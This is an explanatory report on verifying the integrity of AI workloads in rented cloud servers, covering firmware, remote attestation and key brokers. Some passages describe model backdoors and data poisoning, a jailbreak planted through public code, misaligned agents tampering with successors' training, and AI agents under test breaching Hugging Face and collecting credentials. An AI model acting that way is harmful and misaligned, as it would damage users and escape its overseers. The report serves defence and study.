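# Verifying that AI workloads in the cloud have not been tampered with

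## What does a customer of an AI cloud have to take on trust?

Most organisations that use large AI models either rent machines from a cloud provider or send requests over the internet to a model that another company hosts. Either way, the work runs on machines that someone else houses and maintains. Verifying a cloud workload means giving the customer or an outside auditor good enough evidence that the job ran as specified and that nobody read or altered it.

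A *workload* is the customer's job on those machines. It consists of code, data, settings and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. The *infrastructure layer* is everything beneath the workload that the provider controls, from the building to the host operating system. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered code, data, weights or results without authorisation. *Tampering* is any unauthorised alteration, and *sabotage* is tampering intended to degrade a workload or corrupt its results.

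A customer can install a program that inspects the rented machine and reports back, but whoever controls the machine can change the program or its report. Useful evidence therefore has to come from a part of the machine that the provider's staff cannot alter, or from a check that does not depend on the machine.

### A rented server, from the power cable up

A hospital, for example, wants a model to draft discharge letters from its doctors' notes. It picks an open-weight model, meaning that the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. It rents a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and fine-tunes the model by training it further on a small set of its own past letters. It then serves the fine-tuned model to its wards from the same server. This is an ordinary arrangement, and Vultr's *Getting Started*, a cloud company's guide from March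 2026, covers setting up such a server with vLLM, a program for serving language models.

The cloud provider may not run the building that houses its servers, and whoever does controls the doors, cooling and electricity. Google reported in a June 2024 security overview that it keeps some servers in other companies' data centres, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the building operator's security. Controlling the electricity is enough to affect a workload. NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, has six power supplies. According to NVIDIA, each GPU is limited to 1,000 watts with one power cable unplugged and 800 watts with two unplugged, so a technician who unplugs two cables can slow a customer's job without changing its code or data.

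The same machine also holds two Intel processors, two switch chips that link the GPUs, ten solid-state drives, eight network cards for traffic between servers and two more for storage and management. The hospital's weights and letters pass through many of these parts. The hospital therefore has to trust the manufacturers, who control what leaves the factory, and the provider's technicians, who control what is installed afterwards.

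The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small second computer on the server's board that staff use to manage the server remotely. According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, BMCs work separately from the operating system, even when the machine is shut down. A BMC administrator, or anyone who breaks into the BMC, can change start-up settings, install firmware and choose which software boots. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used make of BMC firmware. They also confirmed that they could use the BMC to switch off Secure Boot, the check that lets only signed software start. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendor so that it could fix them, but the BMC's control over the server is part of its design.

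Firmware is the software built into a machine's components. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists separate version numbers for the BMC, the BIOS (the first program the main processors run), the GPUs, the switch chips, several logic chips and even the power supplies. The vendors write this code, and the provider chooses when to install it. NVIDIA's later *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists new versions of both the BMC and the BIOS. The hospital therefore needs to know whether each version is one that the vendor released, and somebody has to keep the list of those versions. A check that the firmware "has not changed" would raise an alarm every few months, even on a machine that nobody had tampered with.

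A hypervisor often runs above the firmware, dividing one physical machine into several virtual ones and giving each a share of memory. Typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, according to *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* by Liguori, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, which sells an alternative. A customer who rents a whole machine may have no hypervisor underneath, but the BMC and the firmware remain. The provider also controls storage and the network. Google encrypts stored data by default with keys that it holds, and it encrypts traffic between machines, except for some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside the guarded part of a data centre.

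According to CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?*, clients of its GPU cloud are responsible for the guest operating system, applications and data, while CoreWeave is responsible for the physical, network, compute and platform layers. The hospital is therefore responsible for the GPU driver, vLLM, the model's weights and its answers. But a DGX B200 comes with Linux, the GPU driver and container software already installed, so a hospital that keeps this software also trusts whoever put it together.

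This division is a problem because control of a lower layer of the system gives control over the layers above it. Someone who can write to the host's memory or replace its firmware may be able to alter the model's weights after they load, or change an answer on its way to the ward. The contract makes the hospital responsible for its model, but without special hardware the hospital cannot protect the model from someone who controls the layers beneath it.

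### Renting, calling and auditing

How much a customer has to take on trust depends on what it buys. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, makes this point about cloud services in general. The hospital rents machines as a developer. It chose the model and has the weights file, so it can compare what it put on the server with what it finds there later.

A customer who calls a hosted model has much less evidence to go on. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of such services, notes that in a public service the provider controls the model, the program that runs it and the interface, and that the customer can see what ran and how much it cost only through the interface. Model substitution, which is serving a cheaper or modified model under the name of the promised one, requires no break-in. The service may also involve several companies.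 A reseller can stand between the customer and the provider, and, as Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* points out, the owner of the machines may not be the builder of the model. A firm that hosts a model on rented servers has to trust the owner of those servers, as the hospital does, and the firm's users have to trust the firm. The hospital's doctors likewise have to trust the hospital once they start relying on the letters.

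An outside auditor, such as a regulator or an insurer, controls nothing in the stack and is usually not allowed to see all of it. The hospital cannot hand over patient records for an audit, and the provider will not want to open its network. The auditor must also consider that the renter and the provider may both be misleading it, for instance about how a model was trained.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties that distrust one another. Model owners fear that the infrastructure provider will steal their weights, the provider fears that a tenant's code is malicious, and data owners distrust both. Evidence that satisfies one party by exposing another's secrets will not get used. A customer also cannot impose strong verification on its own. Zhou and colleagues looked at ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms for protection against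 the provider and found none that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

### Three properties that fail separately

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. The *information security* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definitions of these terms from federal law. *Confidentiality* means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, *integrity* means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and *availability* means timely and reliable access.

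Confidentiality, integrity and availability can fail separately, and encryption does not guarantee all three, though people often treat it as if it did. In the hospital example, suppose a technician copies a disk of unencrypted doctors' notes. The notes are no longer confidential, but the model still runs on time and produces every letter as it should.

Suppose the hospital encrypts its checkpoints, the saved copies of the model. A storage administrator who cannot read them can still replace this month's file with last month's. The old file decrypts normally, and the wards start getting letters from a model that lacks the hospital's fix for a dosage error. The administrator has compromised the model's integrity without reading it. Health Data Management's *New guidance lays out HIPAA obligations for cloud computing* quotes the US health department as saying that encryption "does not maintain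 the integrity and availability" of patient records.

The provider might also shut the server down over a disputed invoice. The hospital would lose availability, though no data would have been leaked or changed. Protective hardware can't prevent this, and NVIDIA concedes that an operator can still terminate a protected workload or refuse to schedule it. Integrity is still harder to obtain than availability, because the hospital will notice an outage within minutes but may never notice the old checkpoint.

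### Hashes, signatures, commitments and roots of trust

A *hash* is a short string computed from a file, using a function for which nobody knows how to find two different files that give the same string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whether the input is the text "abc", whose hash begins ba7816bf, or a model of several hundred gigabytes. If the hospital writes down the hash of its checkpoint on Monday and gets a different value on Friday, the file has changed. When a machine records a hash of each piece of firmware or software as it loads, the hash is called a *measurement*, and the known-good value to compare it with is called a *reference value*.

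The hash check depends on where the known-good value came from. If the hospital took the developer's hash from the same website as the weights, an intruder who swapped the file could have swapped the hash too. To guard against this, the developer can use a private key to compute a *digital signature* from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the hospital has the right public key, it then knows who vouched for the file, but not whether the file is any good.

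A *commitment* fixes data now so that it can be revealed later. For example, a doctor might want to record her guess about a patient's blood group without revealing it before the laboratory reports. If she gave a colleague a hash of the guess alone, the colleague could hash all eight common blood groups and find the match. So she adds a long random string to the guess before hashing it. Later she reveals the guess and the string, and the colleague can confirm that she did not change her guess. A provider can commit to the checkpoints of a training run in much the same way, and an auditor can later ask to see any of them.

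Each of these checks relies on another component. The hash of the serving program is only as trustworthy as the operating system that computed it, the operating system's hash depends on the boot program, and the boot program's hash depends on the firmware. The chain has to end at a component that nothing else checks, called the *root of trust*, which is usually a key and some code fixed in a chip. One example is Titan, a security chip that Google designs and puts on its servers. If the maker of such a chip is dishonest or loses control of the key, every later check can pass even when the software has been tampered with.

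A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the host system should be unable to read or change. *Remote attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the hardware and the software it started, and that a remote party can check. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses "attestation" more loosely, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance and for documents for regulators. A customer who hears that a service "comes with attestation" should therefore ask which kind is meant.

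### What an integrity guarantee consists of

Any guarantee of integrity has four parts: the exact claim, the evidence for it, who checks the evidence, and whom the customer must still trust after the check passes. Vague guarantees tend to be unclear about the fourth part.

Exactness takes some work. Zhou and colleagues define what it would mean for a hosted service to deliver the model a customer contracted for. Let M\* be that model and S whatever actually answers. Then for every request x in the workload

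D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) and M\*(x) are the probability distributions over complete outputs, D is a measure of distance that the two sides have agreed on, and ε is an allowance for harmless numerical differences between machines. A second condition requires the bill to equal the published price of the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that the service really consumed. Without an agreed D and ε, a provider that compresses the weights to save memory can say in good faith that it still serves "the same model", and there is no fact that would settle the argument.

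What a customer has to trust depends as much on who does the checking as on the claim being checked. Suppose the hospital wants to confirm that the weights on its server match the developer's release, and compares their hash with the signed one. If it does this on its own laptop before uploading the weights, it has to trust the laptop and the developer's key. If a program on the rented server does the comparison, the claim and the evidence look the same as before, but the hospital again has to trust the entire infrastructure layer.

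AWS, for example, claims that there is "no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to the host machines of its Nitro platform, or to read the memory of customers' machines. Its evidence is an architecture review by NCC Group, a consulting firm it hired in the last quarter of 2022 (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design" and affirmed, among other statements, that hosts can run only tested and signed software that an authorised service deploys. The customer must still trust AWS to have built what it showed the reviewers and to have kept it that way since.

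A company that submits its design to outside reviewers and publishes the result is a safer choice than one that does not. But a hospital that runs a job in 2026 is relying on a review of the design as it stood in 2022, and no reviewer inspected the server on the day the job ran.

Contracts and legal duties give a cloud customer somebody to sue, but no way to learn whether there is anything to sue about. AWS wrote its limits on operator access into its general service terms, according to Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*. American health law imposes further duties on a cloud company that stores a hospital's patient records, treating it as the hospital's "business associate" even if it holds only encrypted data and no key, as National Law Review explains. Zhou and colleagues observe that customers who see only individual outputs cannot detect a substituted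 model or a padded bill. In seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, they found no requirement that customers be able to verify which model processed a request.

### What the hospital would want proved

Put as exact claims, the hospital's wishes come to something like this:

- The server is a genuine machine of the kind it pays for, and every component runs firmware that the vendor released.
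- The operating system, driver and serving program that started are the ones the hospital chose.
- The model it began with is, bit for bit, the developer's release.
- The fine-tuning used the hospital's letters and settings and nothing else, and the resulting checkpoint really is the product of that run.
- The checkpoint that serves the wards today is the one the hospital tested, neither altered nor out of date.
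- Each letter came from that checkpoint and that doctor's notes, and reached the ward unchanged.
- Nobody at the provider read the notes.
- If a result is wrong, the records allow someone to find out whether a person or a faulty chip caused it.

Several of these claims can be checked by comparing a hash with a known-good value. This does not work for the claims about the fine-tuning and about each letter, because no known-good value exists beforehand. For example, nobody can say what the hash of a fine-tuned model should be until somebody has done the fine-tuning.

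## Who would tamper with a workload from below, and has it happened?

Proving the claims on the hospital's list would take money and effort, so the hospital could reasonably ask who would bother to tamper with its model and whether such tampering has happened before. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) try to identify who might attack an AI model and how. They focus on developers of the most advanced models, but most of their categories also apply to hospitals.

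### Sabotage, subversion and four kinds of attacker

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. In *model sabotage* the attacker makes the model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run. A sabotaged hospital model might write muddled discharge letters. In *model subversion* the attacker gives the model hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. The hospital's model might still write good letters but recommend one company's drug whenever a certain diagnosis comes up.

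If an attacker gives a model a political slant that runs through all its answers, evaluators can find it fairly easily by asking many political questions. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the harmful behaviour stays dormant until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", where a model would scheme on the attacker's behalf without any trigger. They think current models can't do this but may be able to soon.

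They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because performance monitoring and standard tests should reveal a model that has got worse. That is plausible for a crude attack on a regularly tested model, but less so if the hospital's model gets a dose wrong in one letter out of a thousand. A test on 300 letters would then contain no wrong dose about three times in four.

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker:

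- Nation-states, which they consider the most likely. States have money, skilled teams and a history of such operations, though the diplomatic cost of getting caught holds them back.
- Insiders, whom they rate as moderately likely. An insider may be a foreign recruit, an ideologue or someone with a grudge, and already knows where the monitoring has gaps. Executives count too, since they can often override security controls.
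- Terrorist organisations, which they also rate as moderately likely to try, but with cruder methods and less chance of success.
- Misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems with goals that their developers did not intend. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor, though they doubt that current models could manage it.

For a cloud customer, "insider" covers far more people than it does for a company that owns its machines. It includes the provider's technicians and administrators and the staff of whoever runs the building, none of whom the customer hired or can dismiss.

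According to Banerjee and Aarne, the main route for both sabotage and subversion is *data poisoning*, planting harmful examples in a model's training data. An outsider can poison data that developers collect from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text into public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained on them, learned a way around its safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the attacker cannot know whether the planted text will survive the developer's filters. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use later in training is more likely to work, but it usually takes an insider.

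None of this requires control of the infrastructure layer. Banerjee and Aarne give lower priority to direct changes to a model's weights, because these leave traces. Weights set to zero can be found, and adding random noise raises the model's error sharply compared with the developer's logs. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and swaps it in, and they recommend signed checkpoints against this. Their report does not cover bugs planted in the training infrastructure to slow a developer down, although they call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an AI arms race between the United States and China.

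This ranking is a judgement, not based on a count of incidents. It also assumes that the victim keeps good records. A developer that trains its own model has saved checkpoints and error curves to compare against, but a customer who calls a hosted model has neither. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are unlikely to invest in AI sabotage at current capability levels, because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development, but they expect this to change.

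### A provider that wants to save money

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list, arguing that altering a model is less profitable than stealing it or holding a company to ransom. This is a good argument about criminals, who have to break in first, but it does not apply to the provider, which already has access and can make money by serving less than it sold.

A provider could secretly serve a lower-precision version of the model a customer is paying for. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of GPU memory at 16 bits per weight and 70 at 8 bits, so the provider could halve the memory it needs for the weights and still charge the same price. It could also send easier requests to a cheaper model, or stop a fine-tuning run early and bill for all of it.

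The hospital loads its own weights onto a rented server, so it is less exposed to model substitution, but its provider can still cut costs on the machine. Capping each of the server's eight GPUs at 800 watts instead of 1,000 would save up to 1.6 kilowatts, but jobs would run more slowly.

A provider that cuts corners like this would much prefer the answers to stay as good as before, but the customer still receives something other than what it bought. This is the most ordinary motive for tampering. It doesn't require espionage or ill will, and it grows with every request the provider serves.

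### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known allegation of sabotage against an AI training job comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it accused him of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. ByteDance said he had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

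TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that the company issued this statement only after a report about the affair had spread on the messaging service WeChat. By then, rumours had inflated the damage to more than 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars. Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) cites $10 million in its headline. ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

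ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University. It asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode reported that the company alleged he had tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated, and that it went to court because he repeatedly denied any involvement. According to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, the allegations come from an internal memo of 5 November 2024, in which ByteDance also said the damage was limited to one research project.

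The court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*. The award is a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for. The article also reports that investors have since put $30 million into Tian's own AI laboratory. Tian now says he shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers.

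ByteDance alleges that Tian altered code so that jobs kept running but produced bad models, which would violate their integrity. Tian admits something like stopping other people's jobs, which takes away their availability. A finding of breach of contract is consistent with either account.

Tian was working for the company that owned the model, with access it had given him, so either way the interference did not come from below. A cloud provider's administrators have at least as much power over a customer's job, and the law may not do much to deter them. Banerjee and Aarne note that, as far as they know, no American court has yet tested whether the main computer-crime statute applies to employees who subvert a model using access they legitimately have.

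### fast16

The clearest example of sabotage from beneath a program is about twenty years old and did not involve AI. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), first published in April by the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, analyses Windows malware whose core components date from 2005.

The malware's main component is a driver, software that runs as part of the operating system. It loads when the computer starts and sits between the disk and the programs that read from it. When a user opens one of a few engineering programs, the driver changes some of the program's instructions as they are loaded into memory. The program then runs as usual, except that the added instructions rescale some of its floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent fractions. The program's file on disk stays unchanged, so anyone who hashed it on a clean machine would find nothing wrong.

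To identify the programs the malware targeted, SentinelLABS scanned software from the period for the driver's 101 search patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and nearly all the clues pointed to high-precision simulation. Symantec's follow-up, *Fast16*, confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions, among other things.

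Symantec found that the malware acts only during full-scale simulations of a detonation, and only once the simulated material passes a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only when an implosion compresses it. As the density rises further, the malware gradually reduces the calculated pressure. In one variant, the reduction would leave 1% of the true value at a density of 60. If the reduction is linear, the pressure at a density of 33 would be about 90% of the true value. An engineer who simulated a car crash on the same infected machine would get correct results, so the usual test problems would not have exposed the malware.

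Repeating the calculation on a different computer might have exposed the tampering. SentinelLABS writes that verification on a separate system would have foiled the operation, but that it might not have worked in practice because the malware copied itself to other machines on the same network. A colleague who repeated the run on one of those machines could have got the same wrong answer. This is an inference from the malware's design, and neither company has a record of a victim's second run. Symantec adds that the malware kept to local network addresses, so a computer at another institute would probably have given a different result. A cloud customer faces the same problem when repeating a suspicious job on a second server from the same provider, with the same firmware and administrators.

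Nobody knows whether the victims noticed. Symantec says an expert might have, because changing only some of the outputs leaves them inconsistent with the rest. The attackers also seem to have added support for an older release of the simulation software after adding support for a newer one. One explanation is that users saw strange results and went back to the older release, so the attackers targeted that one too. Symantec treats this as anecdotal.

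There is good evidence that a state was responsible. Few others would have had the knowledge of weapons physics or the patience to track up to ten builds of the software. SentinelLABS also found the name "fast16" in a list that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The list contained instructions for operators at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, on how to treat other people's malware they came across, and the entry for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew about the tool and wanted it left alone, but it might have given the same instruction for an ally's tool.

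SentinelLABS does not say who made fast16. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says it was deployed against Iran. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* says only that the United States "may have" developed it. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026), an independent analysis, considers an Iranian target plausible. *A psychological warfare to show off cyber capabilities*, from the Chinese security company Antiy, praises the technical work but is suspicious of the publication's timing. It also disputes that fast16 moves the start of state sabotage back to 2005. American authorship is therefore likely but unproved, and the damage is unknown.

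The driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, and Symantec does not know whether a modern equivalent exists. But training a model also consists of enormous amounts of floating-point arithmetic, and in one respect it would be an easier target, because nobody knows what any given weight in a new model should be, whereas a weapons physicist has some idea of what the pressure should be.

### The breach at Hugging Face

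Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for people to download, and the hospital may well have got its open-weight model there. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. According to the disclosure, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. From there, the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

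Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. It reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (small applications that it hosts for users). It also said that it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but did not explain how.

A fuller technical account followed later that month. According to the extracts in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from 9 to 13 July. It concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. Investigators could match Hugging Face's records with the agents' own logs from a code sandbox the agents had used, so the evidence is better than one side's logs alone.

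It still covers only the actions the company could recover. Dubach points out in a personal blog, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that the agents had obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change and no database write from the machines it examined, but those findings do not cover machines or records it did not examine. A more direct test would compare every hosted model file with a hash stored where the agents could not reach it, but the July disclosure mentions no such comparison. OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it confirm what its models had done.

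So far the evidence suggests the agents took data and did not alter any models. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). But the agents obtained the kind of access a saboteur would want, which is in tension with Banerjee and Aarne's doubts about what AI agents can currently do. A hospital that had checked its download against the developer's signed hash would not have needed to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

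### What would a customer notice?

Very few cases of sabotage against AI workloads have been publicly documented. None of these cases shows anyone altering a customer's AI workload from a cloud provider's infrastructure layer. Tian worked for the model's owner, fast16 attacked physics software, and Hugging Face found no altered models.

Few cases are known, perhaps because such sabotage is rare, as Banerjee and Aarne's footnote would suggest, or because victims fail to notice it or prefer not to talk about it. Someone uploaded part of fast16 to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, nearly a decade ago, and almost no antivirus product flags it even now. ByteDance confirmed its case only once rumours were circulating. Counting known cases is therefore a poor way to estimate the risk. An ordinary hospital probably has less to fear from a foreign intelligence service than from a provider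 that cuts corners or an administrator with a grudge.

What a customer would notice depends on what the attacker changes and on how much of the system the customer can see.

| Alteration | What the hospital would notice on its rented server | What a customer of a hosted model would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Slower jobs | Longer runs and a larger bill. GPU monitoring may show the cause, if nobody has altered the monitoring. | Longer waits, much like those of a busy service |
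| Skewed arithmetic | Large errors make training fail or turn the letters into nonsense. Small errors look like a mediocre model or a faulty chip. | Slightly worse answers, if anything |
| Swapped weights | A hash that no longer matches, if the hospital checks the file on a machine it trusts. A change made in memory after loading leaves the file intact. | Perhaps a change in style or quality. A backdoored model seems normal until the trigger appears. |
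| Changed prompts (someone adds or removes text before the model reads it) | Letters that ignore the doctor's notes or instructions, while the hospital's own records show the original prompt | Answers that ignore instructions or keep favouring something, and possibly an unexpected number of tokens on the bill |
| Altered training data | A changed hash, if the hospital recorded one beforehand. Otherwise, a model with odd habits that it could have picked up from the old letters. | Nothing, until a question touches the altered subject |

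## How does a GPU server prove what it is running?

The hospital would miss many of these alterations if it checked only its bills, files and letters. Remote attestation lets it also check signed reports from the hardware. The hospital's server has to produce two kinds of report, one from its Intel processors and one from its NVIDIA GPUs. According to Intel (2026), a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE, because trust in it depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

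### Keys and a chain of hashes

NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU when it makes the chip. According to NVIDIA, software, firmware and the host system never have access to this key. The company also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone who trusts NVIDIA can recognise a genuine GPU.

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, examined how this works on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. Each time the GPU starts, it derives a second key pair from measurements of its hardware settings. It signs the new public key with the fused private key, and signs its reports with the new private key. Much of the design is secret, so the researchers had to infer parts of it. NVIDIA's patents and one of its talks give different accounts of which of the GPU's security processors produces the report. For the Intel processor, a protected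 program on the host signs the reports with a key that can be verified with Intel's certificates.

After power-on, each piece of firmware checks and starts the next. Secure Boot checks only signatures, so it can accept an old signed release with a known flaw. *Measured boot* records a hash of each component before it runs, so that someone reading the record later can decide whether those components are acceptable.

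A server starts many components, so the processor combines their hashes in a few registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice to such a register. It can only extend it:

new register = hash(old register, hash of the next component)

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Suppose the register's new value is the last two digits of 7 times its old value, plus the component's hash. The register starts at 0, and the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the serving program have hashes of 41, 17 and 58.

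- After the firmware: 7 × 0 + 41 = 41, so the register holds 41.
- After the kernel: 7 × 41 + 17 = 304, so it holds 04.
- After the serving program: 7 × 4 + 58 = 86, so it holds 86.

If someone alters the kernel so that its hash becomes 18, the register goes through 41 and 05 and ends at 93. The final value is wrong even though the firmware and the serving program are unchanged. The value also depends on the loading order, so loading the original kernel before the firmware would give 78.

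An attacker with the altered kernel could easily defeat the toy hash by finding a serving program with a hash of 51, because 7 × 5 + 51 is 86 again. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-384, which Intel uses, nobody knows how to find such a replacement. A malicious kernel also can't erase its own hash, because the firmware records it before the kernel starts and only a restart clears the register.

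### The virtual machine and its GPUs

To use these protections, the hospital runs its job in a confidential virtual machine, which in this case takes up the whole server. Intel's technology for this is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). The provider's hypervisor still starts the virtual machine and gives it memory and processor time, but the processor encrypts that memory with a temporary key created for this virtual machine alone. The processor also measures the virtual machine's startup firmware, which then measures the kernel.

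The GPUs must be in confidential mode, which takes effect after a reset. In normal mode, an administrator of the host can read and change a GPU's memory and control registers. In confidential mode, a firewall inside the GPU blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte control-register space, four bytes at a time. Of more than four million reads, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what these fields do, and the researchers asked the company why they remain visible.

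NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that confidential mode also limits the BMC, the server's management computer. The BMC can no longer reach the customer's data on the GPU and can read only basic information about the card's health.

Data still has to cross PCIe, the connection between the main processors and the GPUs, where someone could attach a device to read or alter it. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU therefore set up an encrypted session. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret that an eavesdropper can't work out, even by reading every message between them. The driver uses the GPU's certificate to confirm that it is connected to a real GPU and not to a device in between. The two sides then derive separate keys from the shared secret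 for different kinds of traffic. An H100 uses 44 of these keys.

### The challenge, the reports and the key

A provider could save a good report in January and present it again in June. To prevent this, the verifier, the program that checks the evidence, first sends the GPU a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before. The GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the whole report. The verifier rejects any report with the wrong nonce, even if the signature is valid.

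An H100's report has 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier checks the certificate chain, checks with NVIDIA that it has not revoked any of the certificates, and checks the report's signature. The driver supplies part of the chain, and a tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for the reported versions and compares the measurements with them.

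NVIDIA can publish reference values for its own firmware and driver, but the hospital has to record the values for the kernel and serving program itself when it builds the virtual machine, because only the hospital knows which ones it chose. Many organisations seem to find such work hard. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, and the research firm IDC, 84% of respondents reported challenges with validating attestation, according to VentureBeat.

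Intel recommends checking both kinds of report together. Its Trust Authority service checks the TDX report, passes the evidence for up to eight GPUs to NVIDIA's checking service, and returns all the results in one signed token. A customer can replace the call to NVIDIA's service with a local verifier, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

The processor's report is useful even if the GPUs are the main concern. The program that checks the GPUs can run inside the virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues say the user chooses whether to let a GPU start work once the checks have passed. Someone who replaced that program could approve any GPU. The processor's report would reveal the replacement, as long as the measurements cover the program.

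The hospital also needs a failed check to stop the job. It encrypts its weights before uploading them and leaves the decryption key with a *key broker*, a program that releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. In NVIDIA's design, software in the virtual machine sends the evidence to the broker, receives a token if the evidence passes, and uses the token to request the key. The broker should run somewhere the provider cannot alter it, because otherwise the provider's staff could change the broker's rules and take the key.

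A dishonest provider might also forward a genuine report from a clean machine and try to collect the weights' key on a compromised one. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, that guards against this by tying each report to a transport key specific to that launch. The broker then encrypts the weights' key so that only the attested workload can decrypt it.

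OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public version offers weaker evidence because its quick demonstration uses synthetic reports and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. A customer can therefore pass all 91 tests without learning anything about its own hardware.

### One start accepted, one refused

Suppose the hospital restarts its server. Its key broker, on a computer in the hospital's own building, sends a fresh nonce. The TDX report contains the register value that the hospital recorded when it built the virtual machine. All eight GPU reports contain the nonce, and the resulting token has the same fields as Intel's published sample. For each GPU, the token lists Secure Boot as on, debugging as off, the certificates as valid and the measurements as matching. The broker then releases the key,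 and the virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory so that the server can produce the wards' letters.

The checks can be quick. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations of a virtual machine with one H200, a later Hopper GPU. The hospital's checks would probably take longer. The researchers ran the verifier on the same server to avoid network delays, and they skipped one check of the Intel report because their system was a pre-production model.

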